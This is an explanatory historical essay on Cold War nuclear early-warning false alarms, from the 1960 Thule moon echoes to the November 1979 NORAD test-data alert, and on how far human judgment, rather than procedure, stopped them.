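# How human operators overruled false alarms in nuclear early warning, and how typical those cases were

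## How missile warning works and where a person can stop an alarm

An early warning system is the set of sensors, computers, communication links and command posts that a country uses to detect and assess a missile attack. The United States and the Soviet Union both built these systems during the Cold War, and their equipment several times gave false warnings of nuclear attack. The best-known false alarms occurred in November 1979 and June 1980 at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US–Canadian command that assesses threats to the continent, and in September 1983 in the Soviet satellite warning system. Each time, people concluded that the warning was false, and neither country launched missiles in response.

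Harold Brown was US secretary of defense during the first two episodes. In June 1980 he told President Carter to expect more false alerts, but wrote that "human safeguards" left no chance of anyone taking an irretrievable step, according to memoranda in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who has studied nuclear accidents, finds this too optimistic because the same errors during a political crisis, or at the moment of a Soviet missile test, might have set off a more dangerous response. Choosing between the two views requires knowing what people did in each episode and what would have happened anyway under the warning systems and procedures in place.

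### From rocket plume to command post

A large ballistic missile burns its motors for some minutes after launch and gives off hundreds of kilowatts of infrared radiation, which satellites can detect from very far away. In the United States, the Defense Support Program satellites, in service from the early 1970s, gave the first indication of a launch. The system compared each infrared signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee by two of its members (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). Operators had plenty of practice with these satellites, which recorded launches somewhere in the world almost every day, as Odom (1978), a military officer on the White House staff, noted in the memorandum *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit*.

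Ground radar next tracks the missile or warhead as a solid object, so it can predict the point of impact. The main radars facing the Soviet Union stood in Greenland, Alaska and Britain. Others, including the Pave Paws pair on the Atlantic and Pacific coasts, scanned for missiles launched from submarines.

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the central United States. *MX Missile Basing*, a 1981 study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, describes what a commander could hope to know during the flight. The study considers a hypothetical future system, but the flight times are the same for any system.

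| Minutes after launch | Source of evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Almost at once | Infrared satellites | Number and type of missiles, rough launch sites |
| About 5 | More satellite data | Which broad region the missiles are heading for |
| About 15 | Ground radar | Predicted impact points, including which missile fields and cities |
| 20 to 25 | None needed | End of the time for deciding to launch missiles before they are hit |
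| About 30 | Detonations | Certainty |

A submarine attack would leave less time to respond. A missile launched from a submarine near the US coast could reach Washington in 5 to 10 minutes and the middle of the country in 8 to 15. Such missiles could destroy command posts and radars well before the first ICBM arrived.

The data went to four command posts: NORAD inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars fed all four posts directly, while the other sensors fed only NORAD, which analysed the data and sent the results on. So for a submarine attack, a duty officer at SAC could compare two displays, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD's computers. If the two differed,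 the officer had a reason to suspect the computers.

The time a president would have to make a decision is less clear than the half-hour flight time. In October 1977 the deputy secretary of defense, Charles Duncan, told Carter he would have 17 minutes in an ICBM attack and a little over five in a submarine attack, according to documents that the National Security Archive (2024) published. Robert Gates, who served on Carter's national security staff, later wrote that the president would have had three to seven minutes.

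Part of the uncertainty is about how long it takes to launch the missiles. A study by the contractor McDonnell Douglas, released by the National Security Archive (2019), allowed four minutes to transmit the order and 11 minutes for launch crews to receive, decode, authenticate and carry it out. On those figures, a president who waited for radar at minute 15 would have had no time left. Bruce Blair, who was a launch officer in the early 1970s, says the crews needed three minutes at most.

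### Two kinds of evidence

American designers wanted an attack to show up on two kinds of sensor that use different physical effects, normally infrared and radar, a requirement called dual phenomenology. Some things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but they should not produce a radar track of an object heading for North Dakota. The McDonnell Douglas analysts thought the chance of two such systems giving matching false alarms at the same moment was infinitesimal.

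That confidence is justified only if the two sensors fail independently and any fault is in a sensor. If a computer further down the line generates a false warning, the check won't catch it unless someone looks at the sensor data directly.

Richard Cammarota, an Air Force officer who described the chain in Air & Space Forces Magazine in the mid-1980s, wrote that no significant action followed a satellite report until a second source verified it, unless the early evidence from a single source was substantial. He did not say how much evidence counted as substantial. Some precautions evidently did not count as "significant action", because until June 1980 SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack.

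### The three conference calls

When an indication came in, the command posts talked to each other in a fixed sequence of conference calls.

The lowest level was the missile display conference. Duty officers at the four posts compared their data, and NORAD contacted the sensor sites. The call ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America. These calls were routine, with more than a thousand in 1979 alone.

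If a threat seemed possible, officers convened a threat assessment conference, a call that brought in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The call was meant both to work out what was happening and to order protective measures, which are reversible steps that help forces survive, such as starting bomber engines or launching a command aircraft. Some of these steps were taken whenever a conference was called. The Pacific Command, for instance, routinely prepared its airborne command post for takeoff.

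The missile attack conference was the highest level and brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater reported that, as of October 1980, nobody had ever convened one. The National Security Archive describes a procedure in which NORAD's commander started the call and the most senior person on it decided whether the situation required the president, so a person made one more decision before the president did.

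Officials rehearsed the call. In one attempt in 1977, the secretary of defense could not get all the chiefs and commanders onto a secure line, and the drill did not take place, though a real call could have used ordinary telephone lines. President Carter joined an exercise that October. His deputy national security adviser remembered more than 20 people talking, most of whom Carter did not know, and Carter wondering how he could take advice from strangers. These rehearsals suggest that a president would probably not have weighed the evidence calmly in a real alarm.

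### Four jobs, and who holds them

Popular accounts tend to confuse four jobs. Sensing is detecting a physical event, such as a hot plume. Assessing is judging whether the event is an attack. Protecting forces means moving them out of harm's way in case it is. The fourth job is ordering a launch, the only one that can't be undone.

The American system separated the people who decided whether an attack was under way from the people who responded to it. NORAD assessed the warning, and SAC's commander could order bomber crews to their aircraft and have them start the engines. Neither could send the bombers to their targets without a great many further steps by senior civilian and military leaders. Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep this separation and found nobody who disagreed with it, though they admitted that there had been little or no formal study of the question.

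The authority to launch lay with the president or, if the president was dead or incapacitated, a legal successor. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, congressional hearings in 1974 established that no military officer could start using nuclear weapons without authorisation from one of them. But they could give that authorisation in advance. Blair describes standing instructions that delegated some authority to top commanders, on condition that they wait for confirmation of an attack.

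The Soviet side is much less clear. The National Security Archive calls Soviet nuclear strategy largely undocumented. It describes "policymakers" in Moscow deciding how to retaliate, but does not establish which of them had to agree.

### Launch on warning

False alarms would matter less if both countries had planned to wait for the first explosion, because within half an hour it would be clear that nothing had landed. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead has landed, so a country could launch before discovering that the alarm was false. American officials also used the term "launch under attack". The Joint Chiefs defined it in the same way, but SAC used it for a slightly later launch, after the attack had been confirmed.

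The case for launching on warning is that missiles in silos are fixed targets. If an enemy can destroy them on the ground, a president who waits may lose them, and an enemy who expects the silos to be empty has less to gain by striking. Harold Brown made this argument in 1970, years before he became secretary of defense. The main objection is that missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled. White House planners in the Eisenhower years already doubted that anyone should fire them solely because a warning system reported an attack. Odom repeated the objection in 1979, when the option had just entered the US war plan. He thought the warning systems were not good enough and wanted the option cancelled, but he was overruled.

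The United States was deliberately vague about whether it would launch on warning. Under President Reagan's directive on the subject, it would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would keep Soviet planners uncertain about it. Soviet officials at first considered their own warning systems too weak for such a policy. Blair argues that it became central to Soviet planning as those systems improved, but no definitive Soviet document confirms this.

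### Two errors and the trade between them

Missile warning can fail in two ways. A false alarm indicates an attack when none is under way. A missed attack is a real attack that the system does not report, or that it reports but someone dismisses.

A sensor might raise an alarm when an infrared source is brighter than some threshold. Harmless sources are sometimes bright and a real missile may look dim, so with any given sensor, lowering the threshold catches more missiles but also causes more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Hart and Goldwater called the balance a continuing problem. The designers leaned towards sensitivity, so officers routinely had to check and dismiss harmless indications.

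Early sensors were unreliable. According to a 1969 White House briefing paper, 50 percent of the initial reports from one long-range radar system were false. The paper forecast about one false alarm a year from the new satellites.

Requiring two sensors to agree, as dual phenomenology does, greatly reduces false alarms but adds some risk of a missed or late warning. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that two independent sensors each give a false alarm in 1 percent of quiet periods and miss 1 percent of real attacks. If an alarm counts only when both agree, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But the system then misses an attack if either sensor does, so the miss rate rises to 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2 percent. If either sensor alone can raise the alarm, the rates are reversed, with false alarms at about 2 percent and misses at one in 10,000.

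Bowsher, the head of Congress's audit office, described the system's purpose in testimony as "timely, unambiguous warning" (*Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, 1985). These two goals conflict because most of the information that makes a warning less ambiguous arrives later.

Operators, like sensors, face a tradeoff between rejecting false alarms and catching real attacks. An officer who dismissed every warning of a nuclear attack on the United States or the Soviet Union would have been right every time so far, but would also dismiss a warning of a real attack. A record of correctly rejected false alarms therefore does not show, by itself, that operators were good at telling real warnings from false ones.

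### Following the procedure or overruling the machine

Officers have checklists because it is hard to think clearly when they may have only minutes to live. Literal execution means carrying out the prescribed response to a warning indication without judging whether the indication is true. SAC's standing instruction to alert the bombers on any indication required this, and Hart and Goldwater defended the early alert as prudent because aircraft had very few minutes to escape. They also doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every scenario, and asked whether training gave controllers the right balance between following checklists and using their own judgment.

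A person overrules an alarm when they judge the machine's warning to be false and that judgment stops or reverses the response. Crews can start their engines as the checklist requires, then shut them down within minutes because a commander has decided that the data are wrong. Some alarms end without being overruled, because the display clears or because the procedure required a confirmation that never came.

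Four questions help to keep these things apart in any particular episode:

1. What did the machine report? It matters whether the false attack began in a sensor or in a computer further down the line, because that determines which other evidence was available to contradict it.
2. What did procedure require? The answer may be a telephone call, an engine start or a report to a superior, and is seldom as dramatic as a launch.
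3. What did people do? This includes following the checklist and checking other sensors as well as overruling.
4. What would have happened without them? The fairest comparison is with officers who executed the procedure literally. If the next person in line would have checked the radars anyway, the first officer's doubt saved some trouble. If the next person was a head of state with five minutes to decide, it may have saved a great deal more.

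## 1960 to October 1979: the first false alarms

American officers had been dealing with false warnings for almost two decades before the alert of November 1979. In these earlier, less famous cases, one person's doubt was seldom enough to reject a warning. Sometimes people could check it against a second sensor, and sometimes they could use knowledge from outside the warning system, such as the path of a satellite or the state of the sun.

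### The moon over Greenland

The radar at Thule in Greenland was the first in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). On 5 October 1960, when it was almost new, it sent NORAD signals of a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty, according to Wright (2015) in *The Moon and Nuclear War*. The radar was picking up echoes from the rising moon.

The moon is about 380,000 kilometres away, so a radar pulse takes roughly two and a half seconds to go there and back, and the radar sends out many more pulses in that time. If its equipment times an echo from the latest pulse instead of the one that produced it, a very distant object can look like a near one. The 99.9 percent confidence figure could only account for the kinds of error that the designers had anticipated, which evidently did not include echoes from the moon.

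Accounts differ on what made the officers doubt the warning. *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, on the website Today I Found Out, gives the popular version. NORAD's deputy commander, the Canadian air marshal Roy Slemon, asked his intelligence chief where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, and Slemon called off the alert because he didn't think the Soviets would fire on their own leader. Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* gives a plainer account, in which NORAD followed procedure and called Greenland to have someone check the radar.

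The Institute for Defense Analyses' formerly top secret history, *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (1975), is a better source than either. The National Security Archive, which published excerpts from it, says only that people quickly understood the warning to be false. Khrushchev was in New York, so the popular story is plausible, but the evidence for the conversation is much weaker than the evidence for the alarm. Both versions could be true, because Khrushchev's whereabouts could make an attack seem unlikely, but someone still had to check the radar to find out what it was detecting. Nobody could compare the radar's data with data from infrared satellites, which were still about ten years away.

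In late 1961, during the Berlin crisis, signals at SAC headquarters indicated that the United States might be under attack. Fryklund (1962) reported in *4-Minute Nightmare*, for the Washington Evening Star, that crews rushed bombers loaded with hydrogen bombs to the runways of SAC bases around the world. The alert lasted four minutes and no bomber took off. Fryklund blamed a flaw in communications between SAC and the Air Defense Command, but he was reassured that the safeguards had worked and that half the bombers could be ready within 12½ minutes. The crews followed their orders literally, and moving the bombers to the runways was reversible.

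### Cuba, October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, an attack no longer seemed politically absurd. The Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and officers had good reason to fear a launch from there. The BMEWS radars faced north, so the Air Force improvised a southern warning network, code-named Falling Leaves, from three existing radars at Moorestown in New Jersey, Laredo in Texas and Thomasville in Alabama.

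Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) remains the main account of what went wrong with this network, which he describes as a quick fix. On 24 October, the Air Force switched the Moorestown radar from its usual tracking of objects in space to watching for missiles from Cuba. Laredo followed two days later, and Thomasville on 30 October, after the worst of the crisis.

The first scare came on 26 October, when the Moorestown radar detected a large missile rising from Florida. It was an American Titan II on a test flight from Cape Canaveral, and nobody had warned the radar crew. They were worried until they plotted its course with a little more data from the same radar and saw that it was heading out over the Atlantic.

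Shortly before 9 a.m. on 28 October, the Moorestown operators called NORAD to say that a missile from Cuba was on its way to Florida. They expected it to hit Tampa at 9:02, according to *Attack on Tampa*, by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. A recheck of the data appeared to confirm the attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. NORAD realised that the alarm was false when no explosion occurred.

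Someone at the radar site had inserted a test tape simulating a launch from Cuba to check the software and displays. At the same moment, a real satellite came over the horizon. The operators mistook the simulation and the satellite for a real attack.

The episode counts against the idea that people reliably correct machines. The operators believed the false warning, and a second check made it more convincing, presumably because it used data from the same radar and computers. Sagan found that the overlapping radars, which might have contradicted Moorestown, were not operating. The crew had also not received the usual notice that a satellite was due, because the centre responsible for sending it had other work during the crisis. Without a second sensor or the satellite notice, the only way left to test the warning was to wait and see whether a bomb exploded. NORAD could wait because it had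 not yet begun to respond.

That evening the Laredo operators mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. According to Sagan, NORAD staff thought the report came from Moorestown, whose radar they trusted more, and nobody at Moorestown corrected them. By the time NORAD's commander heard about it, nothing had exploded, and officers put little trust in the warning.

Sagan's evidence from 1962 suggests that a crisis can cause mistakes, even though crews may be paying closer attention. The Air Force was using radars for an unfamiliar job and connecting new sites in a hurry, and it had interrupted the routine work that would have let crews identify what they were looking at.

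### The sun and the warning radars, May 1967

On 23 May 1967, all three BMEWS sites, in Greenland, Alaska and England, seemed to be jammed. Commanders regarded full-scale jamming of warning radars as a potential act of war, since an enemy might blind them before attacking the United States.

Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues (2016) describe in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* how the sun caused the interference. Several of them had served in the Air Force's weather service. A large group of sunspots produced three flares that afternoon and one of the strongest bursts of solar radio noise on record. An observatory in Massachusetts measured 373,000 solar flux units at 606 megahertz, the highest reading anyone had made by then. Nobody measured the burst at 440 megahertz, where the BMEWS radars worked, but Knipp and colleagues think it was almost certainly extremely strong there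 too. In late May the far north has almost continuous daylight, and the low sun was shining nearly straight into some of the antennas, particularly at Thule.

The Air Force happened to have people who could recognise this. It had opened a solar forecasting centre in autumn 1965 with one forecaster and one observer, and soon moved it into Cheyenne Mountain alongside NORAD. By May 1967 the centre was working around the clock and issuing four forecasts a day. According to Pratt (2017), in *Benchmarks*, Arnold Snyder, the forecaster on duty, had warned at that morning's briefing that the sunspots might interfere with communications. When NORAD's command post asked whether anything was happening on the sun, Snyder remembers replying, "Yes, half the sun has blown away." He then gave the details more calmly.

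According to the American Geophysical Union's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016), two other facts supported his explanation. All three radar sites were in sunlight, and the interference faded along with the sun's radio emissions. Outside knowledge from a service set up to provide it therefore settled the matter, without anyone having to defy a procedure or trust a hunch.

It is less clear how near the United States came to war. Knipp and colleagues rely partly on their own memories and partly on online tributes to the late commander of the forecasting unit, and people who worked in the service tend to think well of it. They also quote a history based on Air Force documents from the early 1980s, according to which agencies outside NORAD "made uninformed decisions" because they did not know about the storm, without specifying what those decisions were. Pratt notes that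 no detailed account exists of what each bomber base did, though at least a few crews ran to their aircraft and some may have gone as far as the runway.

The accounts also differ on timing. Al Buckles, a controller at SAC that day, and his colleagues decided after about ten minutes that the cause was natural, according to National Geographic's *How Sun-Watchers Stopped World War III in 1967*. Pratt says that commanders were confident of this within an hour of the radar blackouts. Both may be right if the duty officers decided first and the rest of the chain of command took longer. In any case, Buckles and his colleagues did not call the president.

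The interference would have faded even without the forecasters. The greater danger was that SAC might have launched its bombers as a precaution before then. Knipp and colleagues argue that the Soviets might have seen a launch as a provocation, and that the storm would have made it hard to recall the aircraft by radio. They add that crews were trained to complete the mission unless clearly recalled. That is hard to reconcile with Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report, which said that senior leaders then had to take many further steps to send bombers on to their targets. If similar rules applied in 1967, losing radio contact would not by itself have led to an attack. A mass takeoff during the tense weeks before the Six-Day War could still have alarmed Moscow.

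### Two conference calls, 1978 and 1979

By the late 1970s officers could often check one sensor against another. The National Military Command Center convened a threat assessment conference, the second-level call, at 4:42 p.m. on 21 June 1978. The call ended at 4:49, after NORAD found a computer error in PARCS, a large radar in North Dakota that faced the Arctic.

Colonel William Odom described the call that day in a short memorandum to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Odom (1978) wrote in *Daily Report Item* that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the beginning because PARCS was one of the last systems in the warning sequence. The satellites and the BMEWS radars should have detected a missile coming over the Arctic first. If PARCS alone detected it, either all the earlier sensors had failed or PARCS was wrong. Officers therefore had a reason to doubt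 the warning before anyone had found the fault.

It was already the third threat assessment conference of the year. White House notification rules from the Carter years required such a call to become a missile attack conference immediately if NORAD assessed the chance of an attack as medium or high.

The command centre phoned Odom at four in the morning on 3 October 1979 to report that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast of Oregon, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). He told Brzezinski that the experience was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

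The warning came from a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, which had registered an incoming space object as a submarine-launched missile. It led to another threat assessment conference, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. Hart and Goldwater's report to the Senate Armed Services Committee (1980) identified the object as a rocket body in a low orbit that was about to fall back into the atmosphere.

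The location of the radar helps explain why Odom's reactions were so different. PARCS would be among the last sensors to detect an attack over the Arctic, so others should already have detected the missiles. A radar on the Pacific coast could be among the first to detect a missile from a nearby submarine, so a lack of earlier reports was less reassuring. Odom was also hearing about the warning by telephone and had little chance to check it himself in five minutes, so officers closer to the data had to do that.

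### The same errors again

The alarms had different immediate causes, but similar mistakes recurred. A test tape misled the Moorestown crew in 1962, and test data again appeared on a live warning display in November 1979. Crews mistook satellites for missiles twice on one day in 1962, and a rocket body was misidentified at the Mount Hebo radar in 1979. Some radar operators in the Second World War had already mistaken noise from the sun for enemy jamming. When the first infrared warning satellites went into service, people mistook a fire at a broken gas pipeline for a Soviet laser jamming one of them, according to a list of nuclear mishaps from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation.

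Sagan blames this partly on how officials explained failures. They tended to attribute each one to a faulty component or a person's mistake, which let them repair the component or correct the person without asking why the system had allowed a small error to become a warning of nuclear attack. In his view, the false warnings came from deeper problems in the design of the command system, so fixing one part still left other ways for a false warning to occur.

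The Air Force learned from some of these cases. After the 1967 storm it expanded its forecasting, and by 1969 it was watching the upper atmosphere around the clock for conditions that disturb radio. On 15 July 2002 its forecasters warned of a strong solar flare, and a NORAD radar site confirmed that it had detected "multiple inbounds". These were false targets caused by the flare, and this time the explanation was available almost as soon as they appeared.

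That improvement supports part of the case for human safeguards, because officers can quickly reject a familiar kind of false alarm if someone gives them the right information. Sagan objects that the arrangements for supplying it can fail when they matter most. In October 1962, the Air Force already had a routine for telling radar crews about passing satellites, but the missile crisis interrupted it.

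## November 1979: the NORAD test-data alert

On 9 November 1979, the warning screens at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain showed a full-scale Soviet nuclear attack. The National Security Archive, which released documents on the episode in 2020, says they showed 1,400 missiles. The attack was a simulation for testing computer software, and its data had somehow entered the live warning system.

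The fullest account is a top-secret memo from Harold Brown, the defense secretary, to President Carter. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded it to Brzezinski on 21 November and said that it added very little to Brzezinski's own earlier memo but that Carter should see it for the record. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and could question everyone involved. But he was also responsible for the system that had failed, so his account of the facts deserves more trust than his conclusion that they were reassuring.

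### How a test reached the live screens

NORAD was in the middle of a long upgrade to 427M, the computer system that processed its warning data. By 1981 the system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, and was about five years late, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use a standard military computer that was unsuited to processing data in real time. To compensate, programmers had to write more complicated software, all of which needed testing.

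NORAD's officers knew that testing on the 427M computers was a problem. According to the National Security Archive, they told Senator Gary Hart during his visit in December 1979 that they had asked for an extra computer to run tests in isolation, but the request had failed for lack of funds.

According to the U.S. Space Force, the test used a simulated third world war and an off-line backup system to try out new attack-warning software. The simulated data then entered the part of 427M that processed and displayed real warnings.

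Popular accounts usually blame the alert on someone loading the wrong tape. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, wrote that a technician mistakenly inserted a training tape into a NORAD computer. Robert Gates told a similar story in his memoirs. There probably was a tape, because American diplomats referred to a "test tape" and a "recorded test scenario" when they briefed allies that month. But the documents describe a deliberate test whose data went somewhere it should not have gone, and they do not mention anyone loading the wrong tape.

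Nobody has established how that happened. NORAD set up a review board like those that investigate aircraft accidents. The board worked for four months and ran its last test on 14 February 1980. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, then told the Air Force chief of staff that the board could not reproduce the exact failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether the cause was "human error, computer error, or a combination of both".

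The difference matters because training or replacing the technician could easily fix a wrong-tape error. The board's findings suggest a wider problem, since NORAD had connected a test computer to a live warning system and, after four months, its own experts could not explain what had gone wrong between the two. The episode is also not a clear case of people correcting a machine, because a person may have caused the error.

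The 3 a.m. time in the popular story is also doubtful. UPI (2019) reports that analysts watched the attack appear at that hour, but it is better known as the time of the phone call that reportedly woke Brzezinski. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates that call to June 1980.

### The first eight minutes

NORAD's computers automatically sent missile warnings to command posts in the United States, Canada and Britain. The false attack therefore appeared at SAC and the Pentagon at the same time as at NORAD. The automatic link gave the other posts as much time as possible to react to a real attack, but it prevented anyone at NORAD from checking the data before they went out.

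The simulation's designers had meant it to resemble a Soviet attack, and Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell it was false. They started the alerting and checking procedures for a mass missile raid, which he considered the right response. Meanwhile, the duty general at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of conference call.

Brown's memo and a short entry by the Air Force Historical Foundation together give this sequence:

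| Time from the first warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The simulated attack appears on screens at NORAD and the other command posts |
| Under 1 minute | Staff at SAC and the Pentagon notice anomalies |
| About 1 minute | Inconsistencies begin to emerge at NORAD |
| 3 minutes | The test data stop entering the live system |
| Under 6 minutes | The threat assessment conference judges the threat to be false |
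| 8 minutes | NORAD formally assesses that no attack is under way |

SAC and the Pentagon found the anomalies so quickly because they had direct feeds from the sensors. The warning satellites, their communication links and the radars were all working normally. The satellites showed none of the launches that appeared on the NORAD display, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although the display showed more than 200 on their way.

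The satellite evidence was more useful in the first minute or two, when a radar in Greenland would not yet have detected missiles from central Russia. The lack of detections by the coastal radars became more informative as time passed.

Staff at SAC and the Pentagon could bypass NORAD's computers, which let them see that their two displays disagreed. Noticing this took no unusual intuition, but they still had to judge which display to believe. If the false data had entered at an earlier stage, for instance where satellite signals reached the ground, both displays might have shown the same attack. Officers would then have had to rely on the radars, which would have taken longer to contradict a false report of missiles from Soviet territory.

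The six minutes in Brown's memo and the eight in the Air Force history probably refer to different decisions. Brown was timing the conference, and he noted that people had recognised many anomalies before the "official assessment". The Air Force figure covers the time from when the test data appeared to when NORAD stated its confidence that there was no attack. The officers on the call could have reached their conclusion a couple of minutes before NORAD formally stated it.

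This explanation is an inference, and the sources do not fit it perfectly. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), a cable to NATO allies, states that all commands, which would include NORAD, identified the data as false in less than six minutes. The cable may have applied Brown's figure too broadly. The Air Force entry dates the film *WarGames* to 1980, three years too early, but the National Security Archive's documents support the entry's eight-minute figure.

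If the 200 submarine missiles had been real and launched from near the coast, some could have landed before NORAD finished its assessment, by either figure. The doubts that arose in the first minute were therefore more useful than the formal verdict, because a president would still have had time to consider them.

Brown wrote that these early doubts, together with the conference's conclusion, made a missile attack conference unnecessary, so nobody brought Carter into the discussion.

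### What took off

Some units had already carried out their procedures by the time doubts about the warning prevailed. NORAD alerted its interceptor force, and ten fighters took off. They came from three bases in the United States and Canada, according to a New York Times report cited in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The fighters could defend against bombers but not against ballistic missiles. The State Department told allies that none of the fighters carried nuclear weapons and that commanders recalled them within a few minutes.

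The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which the president could direct a nuclear war, also took off from Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. Neither Carter nor Brown was on board.

These take-offs were examples of literal execution. Staff at two command posts had reason to distrust the warning within a minute, but the aircraft still took off. Brown did not give the departure times, so it is impossible to tell whether the staff's doubts came too late or the procedures did not allow for them. He regarded the take-offs as a problem in their own right and told Carter that officials were reviewing the rules for launching both kinds of aircraft.

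It is harder to establish what the nuclear forces did. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher state of alert for any American nuclear force. The cable to NATO repeated this. Several later accounts contradict him:

- Wright has missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews going to their planes.
- The Union of Concerned Scientists, for which Wright was writing, has the missile crews on their highest alert and the bomber crews on board.
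- Kimball has the bomber and missile forces on "full alert".
- The New York Times report cited by Gulf News has missile bases on "low level alert".

Brown's account of the bombers is the most credible. He had an interest in making the episode sound harmless, but he was writing in secret to a president who could easily check with SAC, and he admitted the other take-offs, which were themselves embarrassing. The later accounts may have confused November 1979 with June 1980, when bomber crews did go to their aircraft and start their engines during false alerts. The National Security Archive's 2012 summary groups the alert actions of both years together, which makes them easy to confuse, but its detailed account of November mentions only the fighters and the command aircraft.

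SAC had a standing instruction to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, and 1,400 missiles on a screen would seem to qualify. If the instruction was already in force in November, someone at SAC must have chosen not to follow it, presumably because the sensor display showed nothing. That would be the clearest example of human judgment in the episode. But SAC may have adopted the instruction only after November, and no available document identifies an officer who made such a decision.

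The report of a "low level alert" at missile bases is harder to dismiss because it was made at the time. It might refer to a notification that Brown did not count as an alert measure, or it might be wrong. The evidence does not support the claim that the missile force went on full alert.

### Brown's reassurance

Brown admitted to Carter that the incident caused him "real concern", but he found it reassuring overall. In his view, the extra warning paths had given people the information they needed, and those people had acted responsibly. The design put human judgment "in a position to override computer mistakes". Above all, he argued that the system corrected errors before they could spread dangerously. In a shorter and stronger covering note to the president, Brzezinski described the system as "vindicated".

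The first minute of the alert supports Brown. Two command posts quickly found evidence that a realistic-looking attack was false, and nobody had to ask the president to decide on retaliation. NORAD officers told Hart they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. Officers may still have found the simulation more worrying than later errors, since PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that many did not take the June 1980 alert as seriously.

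But Brown was generalising from one event in fairly favourable conditions. The sensors were working, the communication lines were open and no real missile launch complicated the assessment. Wright argues that the alert would have been much more serious if communications had failed or if the radars had detected unrelated launches at the same time. Such launches sometimes did cause concern at NORAD. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in training, and one appeared to be heading for the United States. According to GAO, this led to another threat assessment conference. A few real missiles would not have matched a simulated attack by 1,400, but they could have made the sensors' evidence less clear in the few minutes available to assess it.

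Wright also thinks that low tension between the two countries made officers sceptical from the start. That may be true. Relations were already poor, and Iranian militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran five days earlier, but there was no direct confrontation with Moscow that would have made a surprise attack seem likely.

Brown was too confident that the error would not happen again. He told Carter that a new rule had "eliminated" the possibility by requiring anyone who connected the test computer to the main system to coordinate the work and warn everyone concerned. When he wrote this, NORAD's investigators had almost three months of testing left, and they never found the exact failure. The rule would make an unexpected connection less likely, but it relied on people following it and did not physically separate the computers.

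A smaller incident in March 1980 again involved confusion between simulated and real data. Technicians were running simulation tests at the new Pave Paws radar site on the West Coast when the system matched a simulated target to a real one, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). The Joint Chiefs did not treat the result as valid warning data because the site was not yet in service. The fault was different from the one in November, but it resembled the test-tape confusion at Moorestown in 1962.

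### Complaints from Moscow and the State Department

Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, was much more concerned. On 13 November the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered an oral message from him, which Secretary of State Vance (1979) sent to Carter that evening. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and said that such errors must be ruled out, "not 99, but all 100 per cent".

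Brezhnev was especially alarmed by reports that nobody had told Carter or Brown. He wrote that the world could find itself on the edge of a precipice without American leaders knowing. His information apparently came from the press. The first news report, listed as NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), quoted defense officials as saying that the alert was not urgent enough to notify top government or military officials. That was partly misleading, because a threat assessment conference brings in senior officers. But Hart later asked NORAD why neither the president nor the defense secretary had heard about the warning at the time, so Brezhnev seems to have been right about Carter and Brown.

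Brown thought leaving Carter out meant that officers had settled the matter before he had to make a terrible decision in a few minutes, while Brezhnev thought it meant that military forces were reacting to an imaginary attack without political control. Brown has the better argument on the risk of an American launch, since an uninformed president could not order one. Brezhnev's concern makes more sense for the risk of a Soviet reaction. If Soviet intelligence had noticed the fighters and the command aircraft taking off, Moscow might have wanted an explanation at once, and Carter would not have known there was anything to explain. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence did notice.

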